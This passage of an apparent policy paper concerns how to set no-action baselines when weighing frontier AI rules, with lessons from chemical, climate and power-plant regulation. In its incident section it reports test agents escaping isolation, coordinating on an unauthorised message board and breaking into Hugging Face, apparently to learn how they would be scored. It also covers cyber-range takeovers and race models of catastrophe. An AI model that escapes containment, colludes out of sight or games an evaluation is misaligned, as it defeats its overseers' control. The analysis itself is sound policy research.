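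California's SB 53 also overlaps with frameworks that developers had already written for themselves. As Singer and colleagues explain, the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and gives government the means to verify it. Much of the effect attributable to the law comes from holding developers to their existing frameworks. It binds them only partly, since a developer may change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

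OpenAI has proposed writing recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A developer's support for such a law suggests that the developer expects little added cost, at least for itself. The added protection could still be large, because the law would also bind the developer's rivals.

### Whether to assume that workers wear respirators

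All these calculations assume that people obey the rules and promises in the baseline. American chemical regulators have disputed that assumption for years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) already requires employers to provide protective equipment, such as respirators, against many hazards. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk and, if it does, restricts it enough to remove that risk. If EPA assumes that workers wear their equipment, fewer uses of a chemical appear to pose an unreasonable risk.

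When EPA reviewed its first ten chemicals after Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, it used professional judgement and available information to estimate how well equipment and other controls protected workers (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick 2026, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*). For one of the ten, the solvent methylene chloride, EPA found in 2020 that 47 of 53 uses posed an unreasonable risk to health. In 2022 it revised the finding without assuming that equipment protected workers, and the number rose to 52 (Bergeson 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*).

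EPA made the change general in May 2024 with its *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024), known as the framework rule. The rule generally bars EPA from assuming that workers wear protective equipment when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. EPA reasoned that the assumption could lead it to underestimate the risk to workers.

Unions supported the bar. In slides published by EPA (2023), labour representatives quoted the American Industrial Hygiene Association, which calls protective equipment the last line of defence, and OSHA, which calls it the least desirable one. Some workers, such as the self-employed, also fall outside OSHA's standards. According to the blog post *Asbestos at Fifth Circuit* (2026), EPA itself defended a ban on asbestos by arguing that respirators often fail in chlorine plants, where heat makes them uncomfortable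 and workers wear them inconsistently. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, never ruled on that argument because it dismissed the case in November 2026, finding that no challenger had standing to sue (Judge Engelhardt, 2026, *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*).

Industry groups answered that the law already requires protective equipment and that the equipment greatly reduces exposure, as the American Chemistry Council argues in *EPA Assumption of No PPE in TSCA Risk Determinations*. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024), business groups told another appeals court that EPA had no substantial evidence for dropping its old assumption that workers wear the equipment. If EPA ignores equipment that most workers wear, it will restrict uses that are already safe and credit its restrictions with protection that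 OSHA's rules provide.

In 2025 EPA proposed to replace the framework rule and to consider information on the protective equipment workers use. It planned to finish by April 2026 but missed that date. After EPA evaluated the chemical dichloroethane in May, a commentary in the National Law Review still expected the final text in 2026, but called it unclear whether EPA would use the information to estimate exposure, to judge the risk or only to write restrictions. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene* reports that EPA left protective equipment out of its findings on butadiene, although it acknowledged that equipment can reduce the risk.

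In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's 2024 restrictions on methylene chloride in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. The restrictions had banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the rest under strict controls. According to Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, the judges held that EPA lacked substantial evidence for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment, and that the assumption conflicted with OSHA's standards and EPA's own past practice. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, concludes that EPA cannot set aside information in its record without a robust justification. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) reported from the hearing that the agency had chosen not to defend some of its policies, so the court may not have heard the strongest case for the agency.

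The court did not strike down the framework rule, which bars evaluations from assuming that workers wear protective equipment until a replacement rule takes effect. In the Fifth Circuit, an evaluation also could not assume without evidence that workers go without it. It is therefore sensible to measure whether workers wear the equipment.

In a hypothetical workplace, respirators block 90 percent of a vapour and 70 percent of workers wear them properly, so average exposure is 37 percent of what it would be without respirators. A new rule with inspections raises the share of workers wearing them properly to 95 percent and lowers exposure to 14.5 percent, a reduction of 22.5 percentage points. An analyst who assumes that nobody wore a respirator before the rule would credit it with a reduction of 85.5 points, nearly four times the actual reduction, while one who assumes that everybody already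 wore one properly would credit it with none.

EPA's dispute is about whether a risk is large enough to regulate, which the act requires it to decide without considering costs. In a cost-benefit analysis, the share of workers who already wear protective equipment also determines how much protection a new rule adds. For frontier AI, the corresponding evidence is a record of whether developers run the tests and controls that their frameworks describe.

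### Evidence on whether companies keep their promises

AI companies' record on voluntary safety commitments is mixed so far. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how far their public disclosures showed that they had kept the 2023 commitments. The average score was 53 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 percent. On the promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights without saying how would also have scored zero, so the figures probably understate compliance, most of all on security.

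OpenAI made a more measurable promise in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI over the next four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that, according to people familiar with the work, the team responsible for this research never received anything near that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

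The security incidents of 2026 happened before the September accord, but they show that a developer with a published safety framework may lack effective controls. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing, and Anthropic alone reported four cases, as Mascellino notes. In OpenAI's case, agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier.

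The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, the American Chemistry Council's predecessor required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that then had no penalties for breaking them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance no faster than other chemical firms, and if anything more slowly. That is reason for caution about the White House accord, which also lacks penalties, although its provision for outside auditors could make broken promises easier to detect.

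Doubt about compliance can go straight into the break-even formula. Let q be the chance that developers keep their promises in a given year, and suppose that they otherwise do nothing. The shares of cost and benefit that would arise anyway become 0.6q and 0.8q:

p* = 0.5 percent × (1 − 0.6q) / (1 − 0.8q)

If the promises are certain to hold, the result is 1 percent, as before. An 80 percent chance that they hold lowers it to 0.72 percent, and a 50 percent chance lowers it to 0.58 percent. A small doubt about the promises therefore removes much of the difference that voluntary safety measures make to the result. The formula also assumes that developers are no more likely to break their promises when the danger is greater. If they cut corners mainly when a race makes their models most dangerous, the rule is worth more than the formula implies.

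### How much safety research competitors choose

Competition gives developers a reason to weaken their safety measures. In the 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would announce any such change.

In a simple model of a contest between developers, each divides its effort between speed and safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort devoted to speed, and if it wins, its chance of avoiding disaster equals the fraction of its own effort it put into safety. It gains only if it wins and avoids disaster. With n equal developers, each does best by putting n / (2n − 1) of its effort into safety. That is 67 percent with two developers and 60 percent with three, and it falls towards 50 percent as more join. A developer with no rival would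 put nearly all its effort into safety, because it would win at almost any speed.

This toy contest leaves out developers' customers, and its percentages are not forecasts. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, found the same tendency in a richer model, where having more teams, or teams that know more about each other's progress, can increase the danger. A baseline that holds safety effort at today's level is therefore too optimistic if more competitors are about to reach the frontier.

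Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, shows how much can depend on the baseline. In his model, a developer without new regulation puts 50 percent of its computing power into making models more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. A regulator can then require the developer to move computing power from serving customers to safety research early on. This requirement lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another.

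Gan assumes that a developer would devote 5 percent to safety without the requirement. The model has a single developer and represents its rivals only by a deadline, so competition does not determine the share. If a developer would voluntarily devote 20 percent, as OpenAI once pledged to do, much of the 24-point fall would belong in the baseline. If competition would push the share below 5 percent, the requirement would achieve more than Gan estimates.

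### Promises made to keep regulation away

Companies sometimes promise safety measures because they fear a law, and analysts disagree about whether such promises belong in the baseline. Some would include them because the baseline is a forecast of what developers would do, whatever their motives. Others object that developers might not do the work without the threat of the rule. Counting the promises could also let a company defeat a proposal by promising the measures it contains shortly before the analysis and dropping them shortly after.

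How much safety work developers would do without the rule depends on whether "no action" leaves the threat of regulation in place. Suppose the yearly probability of the catastrophe without any measures is 0.7 percent, and developers do their 60 percent share of the illustrative rule's safety work only while they expect regulation.

| Government's choice | Cost (million dollars a year) | Expected loss averted | Net benefit |
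|---|---|---|---|
| Give up regulation for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold off, with a credible threat | 600 | 1,120 | 520 |
| Adopt the rule | 1,000 | 1,400 | 400 |

The rule loses 120 million dollars a year compared with holding off, but gains 400 million compared with giving up regulation. Promises made under threat of regulation therefore belong in the baseline only if the government would maintain the threat when it declined to regulate. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, reached the related conclusion that how much pollution firms agree to clean up depends partly on how strong the threat of legislation is.

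Companies intended their 2023 commitments to remain in effect until regulations covered substantially the same issues, so on paper, at least, the commitments would continue if no rule came. Signatories of the 2026 accord accepted that lawmakers might eventually write its measures into law but committed themselves whether or not that happened. President Trump opposes new federal legislation, so the companies had little to fear from the White House when they signed the accord, though they still faced state laws and lawsuits.

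Analysts can guard against last-minute promises by giving most weight to work that developers did before anyone proposed the rule, and by reporting the result with and without later pledges. A developer that wants credit for a new pledge can let its outside evaluators publish whether it kept the pledge.

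## Forecasting AI capabilities and harms without the rule

Without the rule, developers' safety work would change, and so would the models. Models change within months, so an analyst who assumes that today's risk will stay the same can get even the sign of the result wrong.

Suppose the illustrative catastrophe has a probability of 0.25 percent this year. If analysts hold that figure constant for five years, the rule averts 2.5 billion dollars in expected losses and costs 5 billion. If the probability doubles every year as models improve, it reaches 4 percent in the fifth year, and the rule averts 15.5 billion. A constant baseline can also overstate a rule's benefits. If the probability starts at 1 percent and halves every year because defences improve, the rule averts 3.9 billion dollars, less than it costs, but analysts who held the probability at 1 percent would estimate 10 billion.

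The alternative is a moving baseline, in which analysts forecast the risk without the rule separately for each year.

### What a moving baseline has to forecast

Analysts have to begin by forecasting what the best models will be able to do and when. The timing matters as much as the capabilities. If models become able to break into company networks a year before a rule takes effect, the rule cannot avert that year's harm.

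They also need to forecast diffusion, the spread of a capability beyond the company that first built it. Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so anyone can run the models and strip out their safeguards. These models trail the best closed ones by some months. Suppose a rule makes closed developers block a new kind of attack that would cause 100 million dollars of harm a month. The rule averts up to 1.2 billion dollars of harm if open models take 12 months to catch up, and up to 600 million if they take six.

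Misuse depends on how many people would try to cause harm with a model and how many would succeed. Accidents depend on how much work people hand to AI agents and what systems the agents can reach. Accidents can therefore become more common while the models become more reliable. If use triples and the failure rate per task halves, the number of accidents rises by half.

Defences would also improve without the rule, because software firms can use the same models as attackers to find and repair flaws. An analyst who forecasts better attacks but leaves defences at today's level will overstate the harm the rule prevents.

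### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have argued for years over RCP8.5, a scenario that many people mistook for a forecast. It is the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2010, and it assumes a very large growth in coal use. It was the only one of the four without climate policy, which made it look like the default. Its designers meant it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and journalists widely called it "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021).

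Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, called the label misleading. They urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, because more realistic baselines make for better policy. The label can change a policy's estimated benefit. A hypothetical policy that holds warming to 2.5 degrees averts 2 degrees if the baseline is 4.5 degrees of warming, but only half a degree if the baseline is 3 degrees.

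In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, the climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) objected to the article, pointing out that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had already relied heavily on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument. The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not think this changed much of substance. The Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* accepts that such high emissions are unlikely but defends the scenario for modelling future damage, especially in particular places.

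Most of these replies are compatible with the criticism. Engineers have good reason to test a sea wall against an extreme scenario, but an agency estimating a rule's benefits needs the most realistic scenario it can construct, which is also the standard in the 2003 US guidance.

The dispute resumed in 2026. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, an essay that Skeptical Science reposted, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) report that the researchers who wrote the scenarios for the next major UN climate assessment left RCP8.5 out. They now consider its emissions implausible because renewable energy became cheaper, governments adopted climate policies and recent emissions followed a lower path. Critics answer that the scenario was never plausible, so dropping it is no sign of progress. Hausfather and colleagues think both sides are partly right.

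If existing climate policies have helped change the path of emissions, the baseline for the next climate rule should include them. Likewise, the baseline for a federal AI rule has to include the AI laws already adopted.

### The Clean Power Plan's vanishing effect

In August 2015 EPA adopted the Clean Power Plan, which set a goal for carbon dioxide emissions from each state's power plants. Compliance would have started in 2022, with the final goals due in 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, and EPA repealed it in 2019. EPA forecast 2030 emissions with and without the plan both when it adopted the plan and when it repealed it.

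| Forecast for 2030 | 2015 analysis | 2019 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without the plan (million short tons) | 2,227 | 1,743 |
| Emissions with the plan (million short tons) | 1,812–1,814 | 1,733 |
| Cut due to the plan (million short tons) | 413–415 | 10 |
| Compliance cost | 5.1–8.4 billion dollars | 27 million dollars |
| States on course to meet their goals without the plan | 7 of 47 | 27 of 47 |

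EPA's *Benefits of a Cleaner, More Efficient Power Sector* (2015) put the Clean Power Plan's climate benefits at $20 billion and its health benefits at $14 billion to $34 billion, for a net benefit of $26 billion to $45 billion. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Repeal of the Clean Power Plan* (2019) concluded that repeal would have no meaningful effect on emissions or compliance costs.

Most of the change came from the baseline. Between the two analyses, EPA lowered its forecast of emissions without the plan by 484 million tons, more than the cut it had once credited to the plan. Natural gas had become cheap and abundant, the cost of wind and solar power had fallen, coal plants were ageing, and demand for electricity was growing slowly. Many utilities had also promised large emissions cuts. EPA left these promises out of its model because they were not binding, but counted them as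 further evidence that the plan would change little.

EPA also changed its assumptions about how the plan would work. In 2015 it had modelled each state meeting its own goal. In 2019 it assumed that the plan would start three years late and that states would trade allowances within regions, so a state below its emissions goal could sell spare allowances to a state above its goal. When EPA ran its 2019 model without these two changes, the plan cut emissions by about 62 million tons, to 1,681 million, instead of by 10 million. The new assumptions therefore explain about an eighth of the fall in the plan's estimated effect, and updated forecasts of the power sector explain most of the rest.

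Critics disagreed about the new baseline. Bryner (2019), in *Cooking the Books While Cooking the Planet*, accused EPA of arranging its calculations to minimise the plan's estimated cost. The American Action Forum's *Understanding Why the EPA’s Clean Power Plan Replacement Is Regulatory* describes the new baseline as more realistic, although it erased nearly $60 billion in savings that the administration had projected when it proposed the replacement. Emissions data supported the forecast of a rapid decline, since by 2020 emissions were below the level that the plan would have allowed in 2030.

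Other changes make the analyses harder to compare. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Proposal to Repeal the Clean Power Plan* explains that EPA changed the discount rates and reduced some of the health benefits when it first proposed the repeal in 2017. EPA also changed the social cost of carbon, the dollar value it gives to the damage from a ton of emissions. An agency that revises its baseline can avoid this confusion by first showing the result with only the baseline changed.

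An old baseline can also understate a rule's benefits. In 2025 EPA proposed to repeal its later carbon standards for power plants and reused modelling from 2024, although forecasts of electricity demand had risen since then. Resources for the Future's *Hidden Costs of Repealing EPA’s Carbon Pollution Standards* used updated modelling and estimated that the repeal's damage to health and the climate would be four to eight times the savings in compliance costs.

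Nearly all of the Clean Power Plan's estimated effect disappeared within four years, even though power plants run for decades. AI developers, by contrast, replace their best models several times a year.

### The record of AI forecasts

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders overestimated it, and only slightly.

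In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94 percent by September 2026. Todd attributes part of his error to expecting progress to slow towards its pre-2024 pace. More than a thousand AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

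Forecasts of wider effects were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little change in national output and employment by now, and he finds little so far. An analyst therefore cannot infer rising harm directly from rising test scores. The record is also short and mostly covers things that are easy to measure.

Shorter-range forecasts did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. This miss matters because cyberattacks are among the catastrophic risks that the state laws name.

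Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 percent. A regulator who had corrected for the general pessimism about AI progress by adopting the boldest scenario would have overestimated progress in 2025.

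The project's later updates show how quickly even specialists change their forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) barely changed the authors' dates. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Before then, even the author with the earliest dates had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

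They changed their forecast mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times, so one uncertain measurement at one company changed the forecast substantially. An analysis that used the August dates was outdated within three months.

The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Later that month, Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to press reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI then also called for a slower pace but did not commit to specific measures. Analysts now have to decide how long Anthropic's delay would last without a rule and whether its rivals would follow.

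### Incidents and tests as baseline data

Security tests give analysts a dated record of what models can do. In April 2026 a model took over the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 168 dollars.

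A baseline written in March would have missed both results. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what attackers could attempt if they obtained such a model without its safeguards, but they do not measure how often attacks would succeed against a company whose staff are monitoring its network.

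Real incidents add evidence of the harm that existing laws and promises fail to prevent. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for six months. In its *Brief independent investigation*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

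This break-in can inform one step of an estimate, although a single case cannot establish a yearly rate and this one caused far less than a trillion dollars in losses. If analysts expect ten comparable break-ins a year without the rule and give each a 1 in 2,000 chance of growing into the illustrative catastrophe, the yearly probability of that catastrophe is about 0.5 percent, which is the rule's break-even point. If the use of agents doubles and nothing else changes, the probability rises to about 1 percent. The 1 in 2,000 figure is a judgement, and later sections deal with probabilities that nobody can estimate with confidence.

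Counts of incidents also depend on who has to report them. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties start in January 2027, so the number of recorded incidents will probably rise even if the true number stays the same. Analysts who read that rise as growing danger would overstate the benefits of any further rule.

### How competition changes the no-action path

The number of developers at the frontier affects both how fast they move and how much they spend on safety. In an example from the AI Futures Project, three leading companies moving at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field, and the probability of a catastrophe during that time is 75 percent. A "safety-case regime", in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, lowers the probability to about 40 percent.

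These percentages are the group's judgements about one imagined case, not estimates derived from data. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses them as scenario inputs in a model that adds rivals to Gan's earlier single-developer model.

Each developer in the new model chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Delay usually lowers the danger because safety research has more time to catch up. But a catastrophe at any developer destroys the business of all three. Each therefore counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, while it keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. It accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the risks in every month, by at least:

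N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The sensitivity κ measures how much a one-month lead improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and π is the value of winning the market as a share of the industry's total value. A rule that sets the same pace for every developer removes the reward for speed, so each additional month is worth taking if it lowers the hazard by as little as 0.25 percent.

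| Scenario in Gan's model | Months to the end of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 15 | 81% |
| Three developers race | 18 | 75% |
| One of the three almost stops and the others race | Differs by developer | 57% |
| Two developers race | 28 | 53% |
| A common rule delays all three by at most a year | 30 | 47% |
| A common rule sets the pace with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

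Gan chose κ so that the three developers would race at the speed in the AI Futures Project's example, so his model provides no evidence about whether real developers race that fast. It also leaves out foreign rivals and the value of AI to customers, and so understates the losses from long delays. When he starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent. He notes that the median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is only 5 to 10 percent.

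If a regulator used the 75 percent as the no-action baseline, that choice alone would settle the result. Spread evenly over 18 months, it equals about 60 percent a year, and at that probability the illustrative rule would avert about 120 billion dollars a year at a cost of 1 billion. The scenario is useful as a stress test, much as the high-emissions climate scenario RCP8.5 is useful for testing the design of a sea wall.

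The model is more informative about the direction of change. One developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would, because the other two slow down only partly. Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on speed. If the audits led all three developers to raise the share of computing power they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the probability would fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the developers would race faster. An analyst could reasonably include some benefit from the accord in the baseline but should not assume that it slows anyone down.

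Open publication has two opposite effects on the baseline. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could gain a lead, and in Gan's model the developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publication would also give the findings to attackers and foreign competitors, an effect the model leaves out.

### Dated baselines and scheduled revision

Since no single forecast is reliable, an agency can publish several, give each a date and list the assumptions behind it. The table does this for the illustrative rule, using invented probabilities.

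| Baseline dated December 2026 | Main drivers | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Net benefit over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Progress returns to its pace before 2024, and defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find them | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | −1.2 billion dollars |
| Trend | Capabilities keep their recent pace, and open models follow within a year | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8 billion dollars |
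| Fast | AI does most AI research from 2027, and developers race | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 12 billion dollars |

Each driver needs a measure that outsiders can check. For capabilities, it could be the results of the UK institute's tests. For diffusion, it could be the number of months between a closed model passing a test and an open model passing it. The agency should also list the laws and pledges it assumes will last, including the White House accord and Anthropic's delay.

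The agency then revises its forecasts on a schedule fixed in advance, such as every six months, and sooner if a driver leaves its stated range. Suppose the agency assumes in its trend baseline that open models will match closed ones on the hardest test network by December 2027, and one does so in June. The agency would raise the later probabilities and publish the old and new results side by side. The AI Futures Project already plans quarterly updates and lists the reasons for each change. If the agency kept its old forecasts public, others could also score them, as Todd did.

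A fixed schedule for revising the baseline guards against some manipulation, because an agency that can revise it at any time can wait for data that suit the decision it wants to make. Even with a fixed schedule, the agency can choose drivers that favor that decision at the start, so it should invite comments on them before it calculates any results.

Agencies could also ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is with the rule and without it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") among the remaining challenges. These forecasts could mislead regulators because governments tend to adopt rules when the risk is high, so a higher forecast with the rule may reflect that risk rather than the rule's effect.

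Suppose next year has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, with a 5 percent probability of catastrophe, and is otherwise calm, with a 0.5 percent probability. Congress would adopt the rule with 80 percent probability in a dangerous year and 10 percent in a calm one, and the rule cuts the risk by a fifth in both. A perfectly accurate forecaster would then report a 2.8 percent probability of catastrophe if Congress adopts the rule and 0.7 percent if it does not, so the rule would appear to roughly quadruple the risk. To avoid this, the agency can ask forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the rule passes. The same forecaster would then answer 1.1 percent with the rule and 1.4 percent without it.

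## Compliance costs, delayed benefits and activity that moves abroad

The no-action baseline determines a rule's costs as well as its benefits. The illustrative rule's cost of 1 billion dollars a year has so far included everything that society gives up. For a real rule, analysts would have to add up four costs, and each requires a different forecast of the world without the rule.

| Cost | What the baseline must contain |
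|---|---|
| Compliance | The testing, security work and paperwork that developers would do anyway |
| Later release of useful systems | When each model would have come out, and what customers would use until then |
| Weaker competition | How many developers would compete at the frontier, given the cost of training a model |
| Development that moves abroad | Where developers would build and sell models, given energy supplies, taxes and other countries' rules |

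Government analysts usually estimate only compliance costs, as the economist James Broughel complains in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question*. Companies can report what they spend on staff and testing, but nobody can observe when a product would have come out without the rules. The costs that analysts leave out may still be larger.

### Forecasts for the EU's chemicals law

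Since 2007 the EU's REACH regulation has required companies that make or import chemicals to register them and submit safety data. Like many proposed frontier AI rules, it makes companies test their own products and report the results.

In 2003 the European Commission forecast a total cost of 2.8 to 5.2 billion euros, including 2.3 billion for testing and registration over 11 years. The environmental news service edie reported that researchers at Tufts University expected testing to cost about 3.5 billion. Bart Witmond, who reviewed 36 studies, told edie that 4 billion was the best estimate of direct costs.

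Industry's forecasts were far higher. ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, reports in *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019) that Cefic, the chemical industry's European trade association, initially expected total costs of 20 to 30 billion euros. The Federation of German Industries warned that Germany could lose 1.7 million jobs (Carstens, *Chemicals policy ‘threatens German jobs’*, 2003). The chemical industry then employed only 1.37 million people in the whole EU, so most of those losses would have had to come in other industries.

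In its 2018 evaluation, the European Commission estimated that the first two registration deadlines cost 2.3 to 2.6 billion euros, compared with a forecast of 1.7 billion. ChemSec puts the total after the last deadline at about 3 billion, somewhat above the Commission's 2003 forecast, which equals 2.6 billion in 2011 prices.

ChemSec's comparison of that 3 billion with Cefic's forecast is unfair, because Cefic's figure covered all costs, not only registration. Restrictions on particular chemicals cost industry about 290 million euros a year, so eleven years of them would bring the known total to only about 6 billion. That total leaves out chemicals withdrawn from the market. Nearly a third of companies in one survey reported that a chemical they dealt with had been withdrawn because of registration costs, but nobody has a full figure for the cost of these withdrawals.

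The Commission's estimate was wrong partly because it had assumed that computer models would replace many laboratory tests, and by 2011 companies were using them much less than it had forecast. The same assumption explains most of the gap between the Commission's 2.3 billion and Witmond's 4 billion. Companies also reported what they paid one another for existing test data, but those payments are transfers, not costs to society.

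Industry's forecasts were wrong for other reasons. ChemSec (2004) blamed models that assumed companies would never adapt to a new rule. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, objected that the consultants behind the German job forecasts had left out innovation, changing demand and savings from better worker protection. AI developers have a similar motive to forecast high costs. A regulator that counts on new testing tools could repeat the Commission's mistake.

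### Predicted and actual costs of other rules

Researchers who compare the predicted and actual costs of rules find more overestimates than underestimates. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that the forecast of total cost was too high for 12 and too low for 6.

Regulators often overestimated a rule's cost because they overestimated how much pollution it would remove. Harrington and colleagues attribute those errors to baselines that were hard to determine and companies that did not fully comply. Such a rule also delivers smaller benefits than forecast, so an overestimated cost does not prove that its net benefits were higher than expected. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) reports a slight tendency to overestimate both costs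 and benefits in a later set of 34 comparisons.

Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, doubts that any of this proves bias. Costs can run far above a forecast but cannot fall far below zero, so a few very expensive rules can pull the average up. Suppose a rule has a two-in-three chance of costing 50 million dollars and a one-in-three chance of costing 200 million. A forecast of 100 million, the average cost, is unbiased. But it is too high two times out of three, and the average ratio of predicted to actual cost is 1.5.

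Simpson used a test that avoids this problem and found no clear sign of bias. But he had only 18 usable pairs of estimates, too few to rule out a moderate bias. The samples also have selection problems. Researchers study rules that have available data, and they reuse one another's cases. Regulators may have softened a rule after forecasting its cost, and surveys miss companies that closed because of a rule.

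The evidence of overestimated costs is firmer for forecasts by the regulated companies. Simpson describes a study of 12 such forecasts, 11 of which were more than double the later cost. An analyst assessing an AI rule should therefore probably treat the developers' cost forecast as near the top of the range, but has no good reason to cut every official estimate by a standard percentage.

### Compliance work that AI could do

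Compliance costs may fall during the forecast period as AI does more of the work. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI agents to test other models for dangerous capabilities, search for security flaws, write transparency reports and notify regulators of incidents. Agents could not guard a data centre, replace people where a rule requires human testers, or shorten a fixed wait, such as a six-month ban on publishing a new model's files.

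Suppose that AI can do the work behind 600 million of the illustrative rule's 1 billion dollars in yearly costs, and that the cost of this work halves every year. The rule then costs 1 billion dollars in the first year and about 440 million in the fifth. Averaged over the five years, the break-even probability is about 0.32 percent instead of 0.5 percent.

Cheaper testing would also change the baseline, because developers would do more of it voluntarily. Some of the saving and some of the protection would then occur without the rule.

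O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", which would make the expected saving a condition of the law taking effect. In their example, a law on models that could help amateurs engineer pathogens would take effect only once the government found an automated test that wrongly flagged or missed at most 1 percent of models and cost no more than 10,000 dollars per model. This would protect companies from the kind of error the Commission made over REACH. But they acknowledge that the dangerous capability could arrive before the automated test, in which case the law would start too late.

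### What a delay costs

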